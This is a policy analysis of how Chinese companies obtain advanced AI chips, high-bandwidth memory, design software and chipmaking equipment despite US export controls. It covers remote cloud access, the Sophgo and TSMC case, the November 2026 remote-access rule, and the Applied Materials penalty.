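The simplest arrangement is to rent chips that a cloud company already has. In early November 2026 Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips through European "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. American law did not then stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted to run finished models for its users, but it also asked about clusters for training.

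A bigger customer can lease a whole data centre or have a provider build one. The provider still owns the chips and sells a service, so the old rules treated this much like ordinary renting. The arrangement is commercially closer to a purchase, because the provider would not have bought the chips without that customer.

Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary is legally different, because a Chinese group then owns them. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in Malaysia. Some suppliers may have stopped applying this requirement after May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) discussed whether, as a result, Chinese AI companies had acquired Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries without licences.

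On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). BIS also said that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using the chips they had until further notice. It did not define the phrase (Holland & Knight, 2026), so it is unclear whether a Chinese subsidiary that obtained its chips during the confusion would qualify.

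### ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot

The best-documented arrangement is ByteDance's use of Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. The roughly 36,000 B200s were part of a project worth more than $2.5 billion, according to reports cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Aolani had previously owned only about $100 million of hardware, so ByteDance's demand seems to have made the company about 25 times larger.

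This is a lot of computing power by Chinese standards. At the B200's total processing performance of about 36,000 per chip, the chips total 1.3 billion, equal to roughly 82,000 H100s. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and its leading chip is roughly comparable to an H100. By this crude measure, one arrangement in Malaysia could supply two-fifths of the computing power of Huawei's estimated maximum output that year.

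The usual checks for smuggling would not have caught it. Under BIS guidance, as Crowell & Moring summarise it, exporters should be suspicious if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the infrastructure for the chips it is ordering. This check may expose a front company, but a real data centre with a Chinese customer passes easily. An inspector who visited Aolani would presumably have found the chips at the location listed in the paperwork.

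As reported, the arrangement was lawful when the companies made it. Even the Select Committee, which wants to end the practice, discusses it under "What China Can Buy" and covers smuggling in a later part called "What China Must Steal". The November rule still creates some legal risk through its claims about the status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls those claims "significant but contestable".

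There is less evidence about Alibaba. The Select Committee cites a report that the company was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips, but does not say how many chips there were or who owned them. If Alibaba rented them, it was probably in the same position as ByteDance. If a supplier delivered them to an Alibaba subsidiary without a licence, that delivery was a violation. The committee sees a wider pattern in which Chinese companies train their best models on American chips abroad and use domestic chips mostly for less demanding work at home. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) mentions suspicions that Megaspeed also sold remote access to Chinese companies.

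In Moonshot's case, the US government alleges a violation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 is a Blackwell product. Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken American export rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). According to Stan's *White House* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed.

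If Moonshot acquired the servers without a licence, somebody broke the rules. If it only accessed them by renting time from another company, it was probably doing what ByteDance did, and calling the chips "banned" would be misleading.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public could comment. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. The agency also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

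The rule regulates the rental service indirectly, by controlling the chips in the data centre. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China and more than 20 other countries are under such an embargo.

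"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance of more than 12 million. A data centre would reach that threshold by providing such customers with about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The B200s would fit in 42 ordinary eight-chip servers. Aolani's reported 36,000 chips have more than 100 times the threshold performance.

A provider cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading one cluster over several buildings. BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected providers, which might be enough to run models for its customers. This arrangement would be much less useful for training a large model, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly, and a network connecting them would probably make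 the sites linked.

The control also applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre has no Chinese customers today but starts serving ByteDance above the threshold next year, that change of use needs a licence, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. The rule, as Johnson quotes it, requires data centres and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

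Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat should work well against a provider that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less well against one that has already bought everything it needs.

An exemption covers recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. It could matter a great deal to Alibaba and ByteDance, which run some of the world's largest such systems. Its limits may also be difficult to enforce, since the same B200 can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and the provider may not know what the chip is being used for.

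A separate part of the rule requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. Shipments to American-headquartered buyers are exempt, but exporters must report them every month. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. The exemption does not appear to cover the control on remote access, so the American company would still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to ByteDance. Stan reports that the Commerce Department also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

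At least one customer, Moonshot, reacted to the rule in the week BIS announced it, scrapping a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was probably far above the threshold, since 330 B200s would cost about $23 million at Aolani's reported cost per chip. The rule's total effect will be hard to measure because BIS did not say how much remote computing was involved, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes.

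### The Remote Access Security Act

Because the November rule applies its controls to the chips, BIS has kept part of its old position that cloud computing is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict remote access directly, as it does exports. This power could matter most for data centres that already have their chips and don't plan to buy more.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, but the bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In December 2026, The Business Times reported three export-control measures in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and the Remote Access Security Act was not among them.

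The Select Committee recommends passing it, but thinks BIS can do much of this with its existing powers. The committee suggested end-use restrictions on exported chips, which the November rule now imposes, and limits on cloud providers in the United States.

### Does it matter where the chips are?

Supporters of these restrictions say that a chip's use matters more than its location. A B200 in Malaysia can train a model for ByteDance about as well as one in Shanghai, and ByteDance can then bring the finished model back to China. The committee therefore wants the law to treat remote access as "functionally equivalent to an export".

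Critics of a ban reply that the United States keeps some control over chips located outside China. A chip smuggled to Shanghai is out of reach, but a Malaysian provider can record who is using its chips and cut a customer off, so renting is better for Washington than smuggling in this respect. However, cutting off a customer stops only its future work and does not recover the models it has already downloaded. A provider that depends on a single Chinese customer also has little reason to look for problems. The argument therefore supports licensing and supervising remote access more than leaving it unrestricted. The November rule does require licences instead of imposing an outright ban, and its effect will depend on how many BIS grants. Audits of cloud providers could make these licences easier to supervise.

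Critics also warn that a ban would send customers to Chinese suppliers. They argue that Huawei would gain revenue and more engineers used to working with its chips, while Nvidia and non-Chinese cloud companies would lose business. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025) made a broader version of this complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, calling it "poorly calibrated" and a risk to American leadership. SIA represents companies that want to sell chips, though its complaint may still be correct.

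In the short run, Huawei probably cannot make enough chips to replace those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The objection that ending remote access would benefit Huawei is stronger over several years, because reliable demand would help the company pay for expansion. But Beijing is already steering Chinese companies towards domestic chips, so keeping remote access open might not preserve much of Nvidia's market.

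Moonshot apparently does not expect to replace overseas Nvidia chips quickly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the company expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to those chips entirely. This is one company's forecast, reported second-hand. If it is roughly right, losing the chips would slow Moonshot considerably, but it would still release new models.

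## How do Chinese firms get advanced chips and memory made abroad?

Huawei and other Chinese companies design their own AI processors. They would gain a lot by having TSMC make these chips, because SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot match TSMC's technology or volume. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, after the United States tightened its rules. But TSMC has hundreds of other customers, and one of them could still order chips for Huawei.

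### Ordering through another customer

A chip designer sends a foundry the files that describe the pattern on every layer of the chip. TSMC cannot tell from these files who originally developed the design, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*.

A company ordering chips for a restricted designer can claim the design as its own. If the chip is fast enough to need a licence for any Chinese customer, the company also has to understate the chip's performance. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote in a letter to BIS that, before 2025, Chinese companies "could simply lie" to foundries about a chip's specifications and end user.

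Modern processor design makes the deception easier. A large AI processor often consists of several dies, called chiplets, joined in one package. A foundry that makes one chiplet and ships it elsewhere for packaging may never see the finished product.

### Sophgo and the Ascend 910B

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine* cites two unnamed people who told Reuters that Huawei gave Sophgo its chip designs after sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC, and that Sophgo passed them to TSMC. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that TSMC made nearly three million chiplets for Sophgo, which had ordered them as if they were its own products. The committee's later letter dates the exports to 2023 and 2024 and, citing the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, values the wafers at roughly $500 million,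 which works out to about $170 per chiplet.

The scheme came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The teardown is strong evidence of who made the die, but it cannot show how the die reached Huawei. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery, and Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any AI-capable chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced technology, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). (The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.) BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

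TSMC made enough of these chiplets for around a million Ascend 910C processors, which use two each, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*. American officials thought Huawei could make at most a fifth that many in 2025. No smuggling case has involved nearly as many chips. At the price Alan Hao Hsu paid Lenovo, the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent at Super Micro would have bought about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Huawei's processors are weaker than Nvidia's newest, and Huawei still had to find memory for them, but Sophgo's orders probably added more to China's computing capacity than all known smuggling combined.

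In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more for this. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, and the wafers were worth an estimated $500 million. TSMC said it had always complied with the rules and was cooperating. The Commerce Department usually begins by sending a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations and the penalty and gives the company 30 days to respond. Taiwan News reported at the time that the department had taken no formal action. In its August 2026 letter, the committee still described the $1 billion penalty as "potential".

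A fine of that size would be unusually harsh. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives, so its fine was about 27% of the sales. TSMC would pay around 200% of the sales at issue, even though Seagate knew it was supplying Huawei and there is no public evidence that TSMC knew. The best argument against TSMC is that the chip itself should have made the company suspicious, because a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer could need a licence whether or not Huawei was involved.

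### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that makes foundries rely less on their customers' word. Companies had asked for clearer procedures, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology, or anything newer, is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The same presumption applies to outside companies that package and test chips. It covers a great many ordinary products, including phone processors, so the original rule provided three ways to overcome it:

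- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised" for the time being.
- The foundry itself verifies that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and verifies the transistor count.

A foundry can check a chip's transistor count more easily than its performance. It knows the area of each die and how densely its process packs transistors, so it can estimate the count without asking the customer. For comparison, Nvidia's A100 has about 54 billion transistors. The count covers the whole packaged chip because a designer could otherwise stay under the limit by ordering several small chiplets and joining them later. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* also describes higher limits, of 35 billion and later 40 billion transistors, for chips without high-bandwidth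 memory.

The "authorised" category was a temporary measure for chip designers awaiting approval. They had to be based in Taiwan or a close American ally and have no Chinese parent (JD Supra, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*). BIS (2026) extended the deadline to apply for full approval from April to 31 December 2026. After applying, designers can keep the temporary status for 180 days.

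The Select Committee called the transistor exceptions "a fundamental flaw". It argued that a Chinese designer could stay just below the limit of 30 billion transistors, leave out high-bandwidth memory and still get an AI chip faster than the export rules allow. A comparison with Nvidia's H200 supports this. The H200 has about 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance just under 16,000. At the same ratio, a chip with 30 billion transistors would score about 6,000, above BIS's main limit of 4,800 for data-centre chips. The designer would have to use transistors about as efficiently as Nvidia does, which is difficult but conceivable.

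Foundries argue that they can only check the information available to them. TSMC has told investors that it cannot guarantee where its chips end up, and that it could face penalties and damage to its reputation if its business partners fail to get the right licences. A foundry can check a chip against a transistor limit and later prove that it did so. Investigating every customer's owners, and its customers' customers, is much harder and depends on records that foreign companies may not disclose. This is a fair defence for a foundry that is deceived, but it doesn't justify keeping a limit that designers can plan around.

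For over a year, some doubt also remained about whether the rule still applied, because its worldwide licence requirement came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China warned that foundries might take this as permission to send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without checks. The committee said that, to its knowledge, TSMC and the other foundries had kept following the rule, and it asked BIS to remove the doubt.

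### The end of the transistor exceptions for Chinese designers

The November 2026 rule on remote access also changed the rules for foundries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to let the government oversee companies from certain countries when they use advanced factories elsewhere. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, says foundries can no longer use either transistor exception for designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Without a licence, these designers now need BIS's approval, and the approved list includes no mainland Chinese companies.

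TSMC responded within days by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until the rule took effect. If so, the committee was right that the old exceptions mattered, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made those chips.

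Morales (2026) notes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the new rule also threatens non-AI companies' chips for phones, televisions and cars, because the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old and widely used.

It also leaves foundries with the difficult task of working out who owns their customers. A front company in Taiwan or Germany with a concealed Chinese parent may look like a designer that can still use the transistor exceptions. TSMC seems to recognise this, as its guidance calls for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan.

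### Bitmain and "remote poaching"

Taiwan has already encountered Chinese chip companies that hide behind local ones. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET), a Taipei think tank supported by the government's science council, has studied a practice called "remote poaching", in which Taiwanese engineers work for a Chinese company without leaving Taiwan. They design its chips, manage production at TSMC and oversee packaging and testing.

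The Diplomat's *Unveiling the Remote-Poaching Model* describes how Bitmain, which had branched out from cryptocurrency-mining machines into AI chips, arranged production at TSMC. In 2019 Bitmain spun off Beijing Jingshi. The Chinese side supplied the money, and a team of Taiwanese engineers supplied technology in return for shares. WiseCore Tech, a Bitmain subsidiary in Taiwan, secured the manufacturing capacity at TSMC and managed production. Local governments in China used the resulting AI products for surveillance in "smart cities".

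Taiwan screens investment from China and, unusually, some Taiwanese investment going there. Neither system caught the arrangement. Bitmain did not send money to Taiwan through formal investment channels, and most of the funding stayed in China with Beijing Jingshi. The engineers held their shares through a Hong Kong company they had set up. According to the Hong Kong Companies Registry, this company had only the minimum capital, far below Taiwan's threshold for a review.

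Those registry entries are public and help show how the engineers were tied to Beijing Jingshi. They are less useful for finding such a company, because Hong Kong has a huge number of companies with very little capital. An investigator would need a reason to look at this one, such as a group of experienced chip engineers in Taiwan whose employer had no obvious source of income.

Taiwanese authorities raided the Bitmain-linked operation in 2021 and, according to The Diplomat, stopped it. Over the following three years, they uncovered dozens of similar cases. Chinese companies need prior approval to operate in Taiwan, and most of the chip designers the authorities raided had not obtained it. The Diplomat reports no verdict in the Bitmain case, so there is stronger evidence of how the arrangement worked than of any individual's guilt. The practice has continued in some form. *Taiwan is cracking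 down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* (Hale, 2026) reported that Taiwan was investigating 166 cases.

Remote poaching may break Taiwanese law without breaking American export rules. When The Diplomat's article appeared, American controls did not cover Bitmain's orders for high-performance chips from TSMC, and Bitmain was allegedly a major source of demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre chips in the second quarter of 2024. A foundry that checked only American rules would have had no reason to refuse these orders. The engineers also gave their Chinese employer experience of designing for an advanced process, which lasts longer than a batch of chips.

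Low-profile companies can also be used to seek technical help. In a December 2024 report, DSET found that a state-owned investment group in Shenzhen was seeking Taiwanese expertise through little-known chip companies with links to Huawei. Focus Taiwan's *Lesser-known startups could evade scrutiny in China chip sanctions* (2024) quotes Chiang Min-yen, who co-wrote the report, on a Taiwanese cleanroom builder it discusses. Chiang did not accuse the builder of doing anything illegal, and said the case was a warning because the builder had complied with the rules.

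### High-bandwidth memory

Besides the dies, an AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To produce each word or part of a word, a language model's processor has to read most or all of the model's active weights from memory. An H200's memory can deliver about 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can read 100 gigabytes of weights in about 21 milliseconds. With memory one-tenth as fast, this would take more than 200 milliseconds, and the processor would sit idle most of the time. A processor serving many users at once can use each reading of the weights for all of them, but memory speed still limits it.

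China makes almost no HBM. Its main memory company, CXMT, was not yet mass-producing it when the House Select Committee wrote its 2026 report. The three big suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Chinese chip companies therefore depend on imports or on memory they already have.

The United States restricted China's imports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, BIS created a new control category for HBM. It covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) describes the new foreign direct product rules that BIS also introduced. Because of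 these rules, the American controls can reach memory made in South Korea.

Chinese companies had time to stock up on memory. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls, mainly from Samsung. At eight stacks per processor, that is enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. This is one firm's estimate, but it is of the same order as the number of processors Huawei could make from the Sophgo chiplets. Buying the memory before the controls did not violate them, and the later rules could not recover it, but Huawei will eventually use it up.

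More memory has arrived inside finished processors. When HBM is packaged with a processor, the export rules for that processor apply instead of the rules for HBM, so every H20 that Nvidia lawfully sold to China brought HBM with it. The same is true of licensed H200s. The buyers presumably wanted the whole processor, which is worth much more than its memory, but each processor they bought reduced their need for a Chinese chip that uses scarce HBM.

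SemiAnalysis also reported a more suspicious route, in which companies packaged HBM with a cheap, simple chip and sent the product to China, where the buyer could remove the memory. Prosecutors have not tested this claim in a public case. A regulator could look for such products by checking for expensive memory packaged with chips that do very little. TSMC's new guidance may make the route harder, since it bars affected Chinese designers from combining HBM even with 28- and 40-nanometre chips.

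### Design software and the Cadence case

To design a chip with billions of transistors, a company also needs electronic design automation (EDA) software, which arranges the circuits and checks that they will work before a foundry makes them. Chinese designers still depend on three Western suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, though Beijing is backing domestic competitors such as Empyrean and Primarius.

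Cadence, a Californian company, sold design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the US Entity List. The United States had listed the university in 2015 because of its work on supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons research. According to the US Justice Department, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary conspired until 2021 to supply the university under another name, Central South CAD Center. Some of the subsidiary's employees knew that the center was connected to the university. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million.

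The false customer name resembles the Sophgo case, but here people at the seller knew who the real customer was. A software supplier also has more control after a sale than a foundry does, because users often need a digital key from the supplier to run the software. In the December 2024 rules, BIS clarified that export controls can apply to such keys. A supplier that discovers a false customer can refuse to issue new keys, though the customer keeps any designs it has finished.

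Tighter controls on design software may also speed up China's search for replacements. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) argues that the current rules push Chinese companies to develop their own design tools and services, which could eventually weaken American technological leadership. The risk is real, but Beijing was supporting domestic suppliers anyway. A Chinese designer that wants TSMC to make its chips also still needs tools that work with TSMC's processes.

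## How does restricted chipmaking equipment reach Chinese factories?

A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip abroad or order one from TSMC can have it made in China if a factory there has the right machines. Five companies supply most of those machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese factories have legally bought far more equipment from these companies than anyone is known to have shipped to China illegally.

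Chipmaking machines should be easier to control than chips. A chip that costs $23,000 can change hands many times without its maker noticing. A machine costs millions, travels in several crates and usually needs the maker's engineers to install it, so the maker normally knows where it first went. The factory then depends on the maker for parts, software and repairs, often for years, which gives the maker's government some influence after delivery that it lacks with chips.

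More is also at stake in each sale, because a machine helps produce chips for as long as it runs. Many machines can help make both older and newer generations of chips, so the model alone may not reveal what a factory intends to do with the machine.

There are four main ways a machine can reach a factory that the rules are meant to exclude. A supplier can sell it to an unlisted factory, which passes it on or uses it to make more advanced chips than expected. A supplier can also send it through a foreign subsidiary. Dealers can provide used machines and loose parts. Finally, engineers can service or upgrade a machine already in China.

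### What Chinese factories bought lawfully

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, is the most detailed account of this trade. Over 11 months, the committee obtained information from all five suppliers, mostly about their 2022 to 2024 financial years, and reviewed Chinese corporate data and public sources. The committee wants tighter controls, but its figures come from the suppliers, which would rather avoid them. It assumed that these figures were accurate and let each company comment on the findings about it.

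Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That $38 billion was 39% of the suppliers' worldwide revenue. According to the committee's figures in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), China accounted for 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36% of both ASML's and Applied Materials'.

Chinese chipmakers bought this equipment "without breaking the law", according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. The committee itself accused no supplier of a violation, but it had not looked for any. Some illegal shipments by Applied Materials, described below, fell within the years it studied, but the whole case involved only $126 million of equipment over almost two years, about a third of 1% of what China spent in 2024 alone.

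Chinese buyers adapted to the rules by buying a larger share of ASML's DUV immersion machines. They bought 26% of those sold in 2022 and 70% of those sold in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns than "dry" DUV machines can. China's share of ASML's revenue was much lower than its share of immersion machines because ASML cannot sell China its most expensive machines, which use EUV light.

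In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three best immersion models. Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero the next year, but orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. American rules required a licence for the older machine only if it was going to certain advanced factories, and the buyers said theirs would make less advanced chips. The NXT:1980i can also make 7-nanometre chips, though apparently with more waste.

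BIS approved many sales to SMIC after putting it on the Entity List in December 2020. The committee reviewed 262 licence applications that two suppliers submitted between 2021 and 2024 for exports to SMIC and its affiliates. BIS had approved 149 of them and denied 27. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The approvals were probably for older kinds of equipment.

### Substitute buyers

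Restricting sales to a named factory works only if another company cannot buy the equipment in its place. Lam Research's sales suggest that other companies replaced restricted buyers on a large scale. The share of Lam's Chinese revenue from companies that Washington had already restricted fell from 29% in 2023 to 7% in 2024, while the share from companies that Washington had not yet restricted, but would by February 2025, rose from about 10% to 52%.

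Several of these new buyers had close links to Huawei or to companies already on a list. One state-owned investment group in Shenzhen owned two new factories, SwaySure and PST, as well as the chipmaking equipment maker SiCarrier and Pengxinwei, a Huawei-linked factory that the United States had restricted in 2022. Changxin Jidian, an unrestricted sister company of the memory maker CXMT, was a customer of all five suppliers.

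These sales were lawful unless a supplier knew that the equipment was meant for a restricted factory or use. Moving an American machine to a factory on the Entity List after the sale would require a licence. The committee's data show who bought the machines but not whether anyone moved them afterwards. Lam's new customers were building factories and may have been stocking up before controls reached them, which would explain much of the increase without any diversion. Proof of diversion would have to come from inside the factories, for example from a serial number or a service visit.

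Formal ownership is also an imperfect guide to which companies work together. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, but it suspended the rule that November. The committee pointed out that Chinese companies can work together without ownership ties. Countries also list different companies. The Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua is on the American list but not on Taiwan's.

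### Applied Materials' Korean route

Applied Materials built ion implanters at a plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Until 2020 the company sent the main modules directly to SMIC, and the outer enclosure and automation equipment came to SMIC from Singapore.

According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), Applied Materials began planning a "dual-build" process in spring 2020, expecting new restrictions on customers such as SMIC. The Gloucester plant would start building the modules, then send them to the company's South Korean subsidiary with the parts needed to complete them. Workers in Korea would finish and test the modules and ship them to China.

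The company made its last unlicensed shipment from Gloucester to SMIC on 21 September 2020. Four days later, BIS told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to supply SMIC with this kind of equipment. The next day, a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea.

Applied Materials applied for licences too, but feared losing SMIC as a customer while it waited. It valued its implanter sales to SMIC at $112 million to $150 million a year, and its other business with SMIC at far more. Another internal message, from January 2021, read, "SMIC has several of our competitors knocking on their door." The first machine went through Korea that March.

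By June 2022 the company had sent SMIC modules for 54 implanters this way, worth about $118.5 million, or $2.2 million per machine. Two attempted shipments, worth $3.9 million each, bring the total in the case to about $126 million.

Applied Materials' trade-compliance staff thought these shipments needed no licence because the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the goods. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export rules. Their analysis relied heavily on how many hours people had worked on each machine in Korea. The company automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block when a machine passed their checklist.

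Export rules exempt many foreign-made products if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of their value, but BIS concluded that these machines had never become foreign-made. Production began in Massachusetts, and nearly all the remaining parts, including those originally made elsewhere, came from there. One type of module was only stored in Korea before going on to China.

BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the law, and did not charge it with lying about the customer. But the misunderstanding suited the company, which used the Korean process only for SMIC and kept supplying its other implanter customers from Gloucester. Moving production abroad is not always a violation. BIS would have had a much harder case if the Korean plant had built the machines itself, mostly with parts from outside the United States.

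In February 2026 Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods. BIS (2026) called the penalty the second-highest in its history, and TrendForce, a market research firm, said it was the legal maximum. The company must also complete two audits of its exports to China. If it fails to complete them or to pay the penalty, it faces a three-year ban on exporting. Applied Materials said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action.

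The penalty was about 1% of Applied Materials' revenue in its 2022 financial year, and SMIC presumably still has the machines. The penalty may worry other suppliers more than it hurt Applied Materials. Seagate's $300 million fine was larger, but it was only about 27% of the sales involved. BIS demanded the maximum from Applied Materials, which it said had misread the rules, so fining TSMC twice the value of the Sophgo chips would be less unusual than the Seagate case suggests.

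Applied Materials' own records linked each machine to an order from SMIC, so there was no shell company to identify, unlike in the smuggling cases. An auditor who knew the export rules could have found the problem in those records.

### Used machines, parts and upgrades

There is much less public evidence about used equipment. When a factory replaces a machine, a dealer may buy it and resell it, and the maker may not hear about the sale until the new owner asks for help. The law can also be complicated, because Dutch licensing mainly covers exports from the Netherlands. A Korean factory selling an old ASML machine would have to consider Korean law and possibly the American foreign direct product rule.

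The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends that suppliers sell only to the final user, notify BIS of each export and fit machines with location-tracking technology. These measures would make new machines easier to track but would do less about machines already on the used market.

Parts are easier to move than whole machines. Chinese equipment makers can build them into their own products, and factories can use them to improve machines they already own. Some parts are very hard to replace. ASML buys its most important optics from a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, and has said it could not stay in business for long without them. Chinese equipment makers have no comparable supplier, which is why the committee also wants controls on parts.

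Chinese factories have reportedly used parts from the second-hand market to upgrade older ASML immersion machines. To print 7-nanometre chips with DUV light, a factory has to expose some layers several times, because a single exposure cannot print lines close enough together. Each exposure has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. A better wafer stage (the part that holds and moves the wafer) or better sensors can reduce alignment errors and increase the number of working chips.

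An upgrade like this could narrow the difference between the NXT:1980i, which China could still buy, and the machines that the Netherlands restricted in 2023, but it would not turn a DUV machine into an EUV machine. Its legality depends on where the parts come from, who installs them and what the factory makes, so a report of an upgraded machine is not proof of a violation.

Huali, a Shanghai foundry in the Hua Hong group, is reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre production line. If it succeeds, China will have another source of advanced chips besides SMIC. Hua Hong is better known for older generations of chips, and a supplier could have legitimately sold it immersion machines to make them. The group could then use the same machines in the same plant to help make 7-nanometre chips, and customs records would not show the change in use.

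### Servicing after the sale

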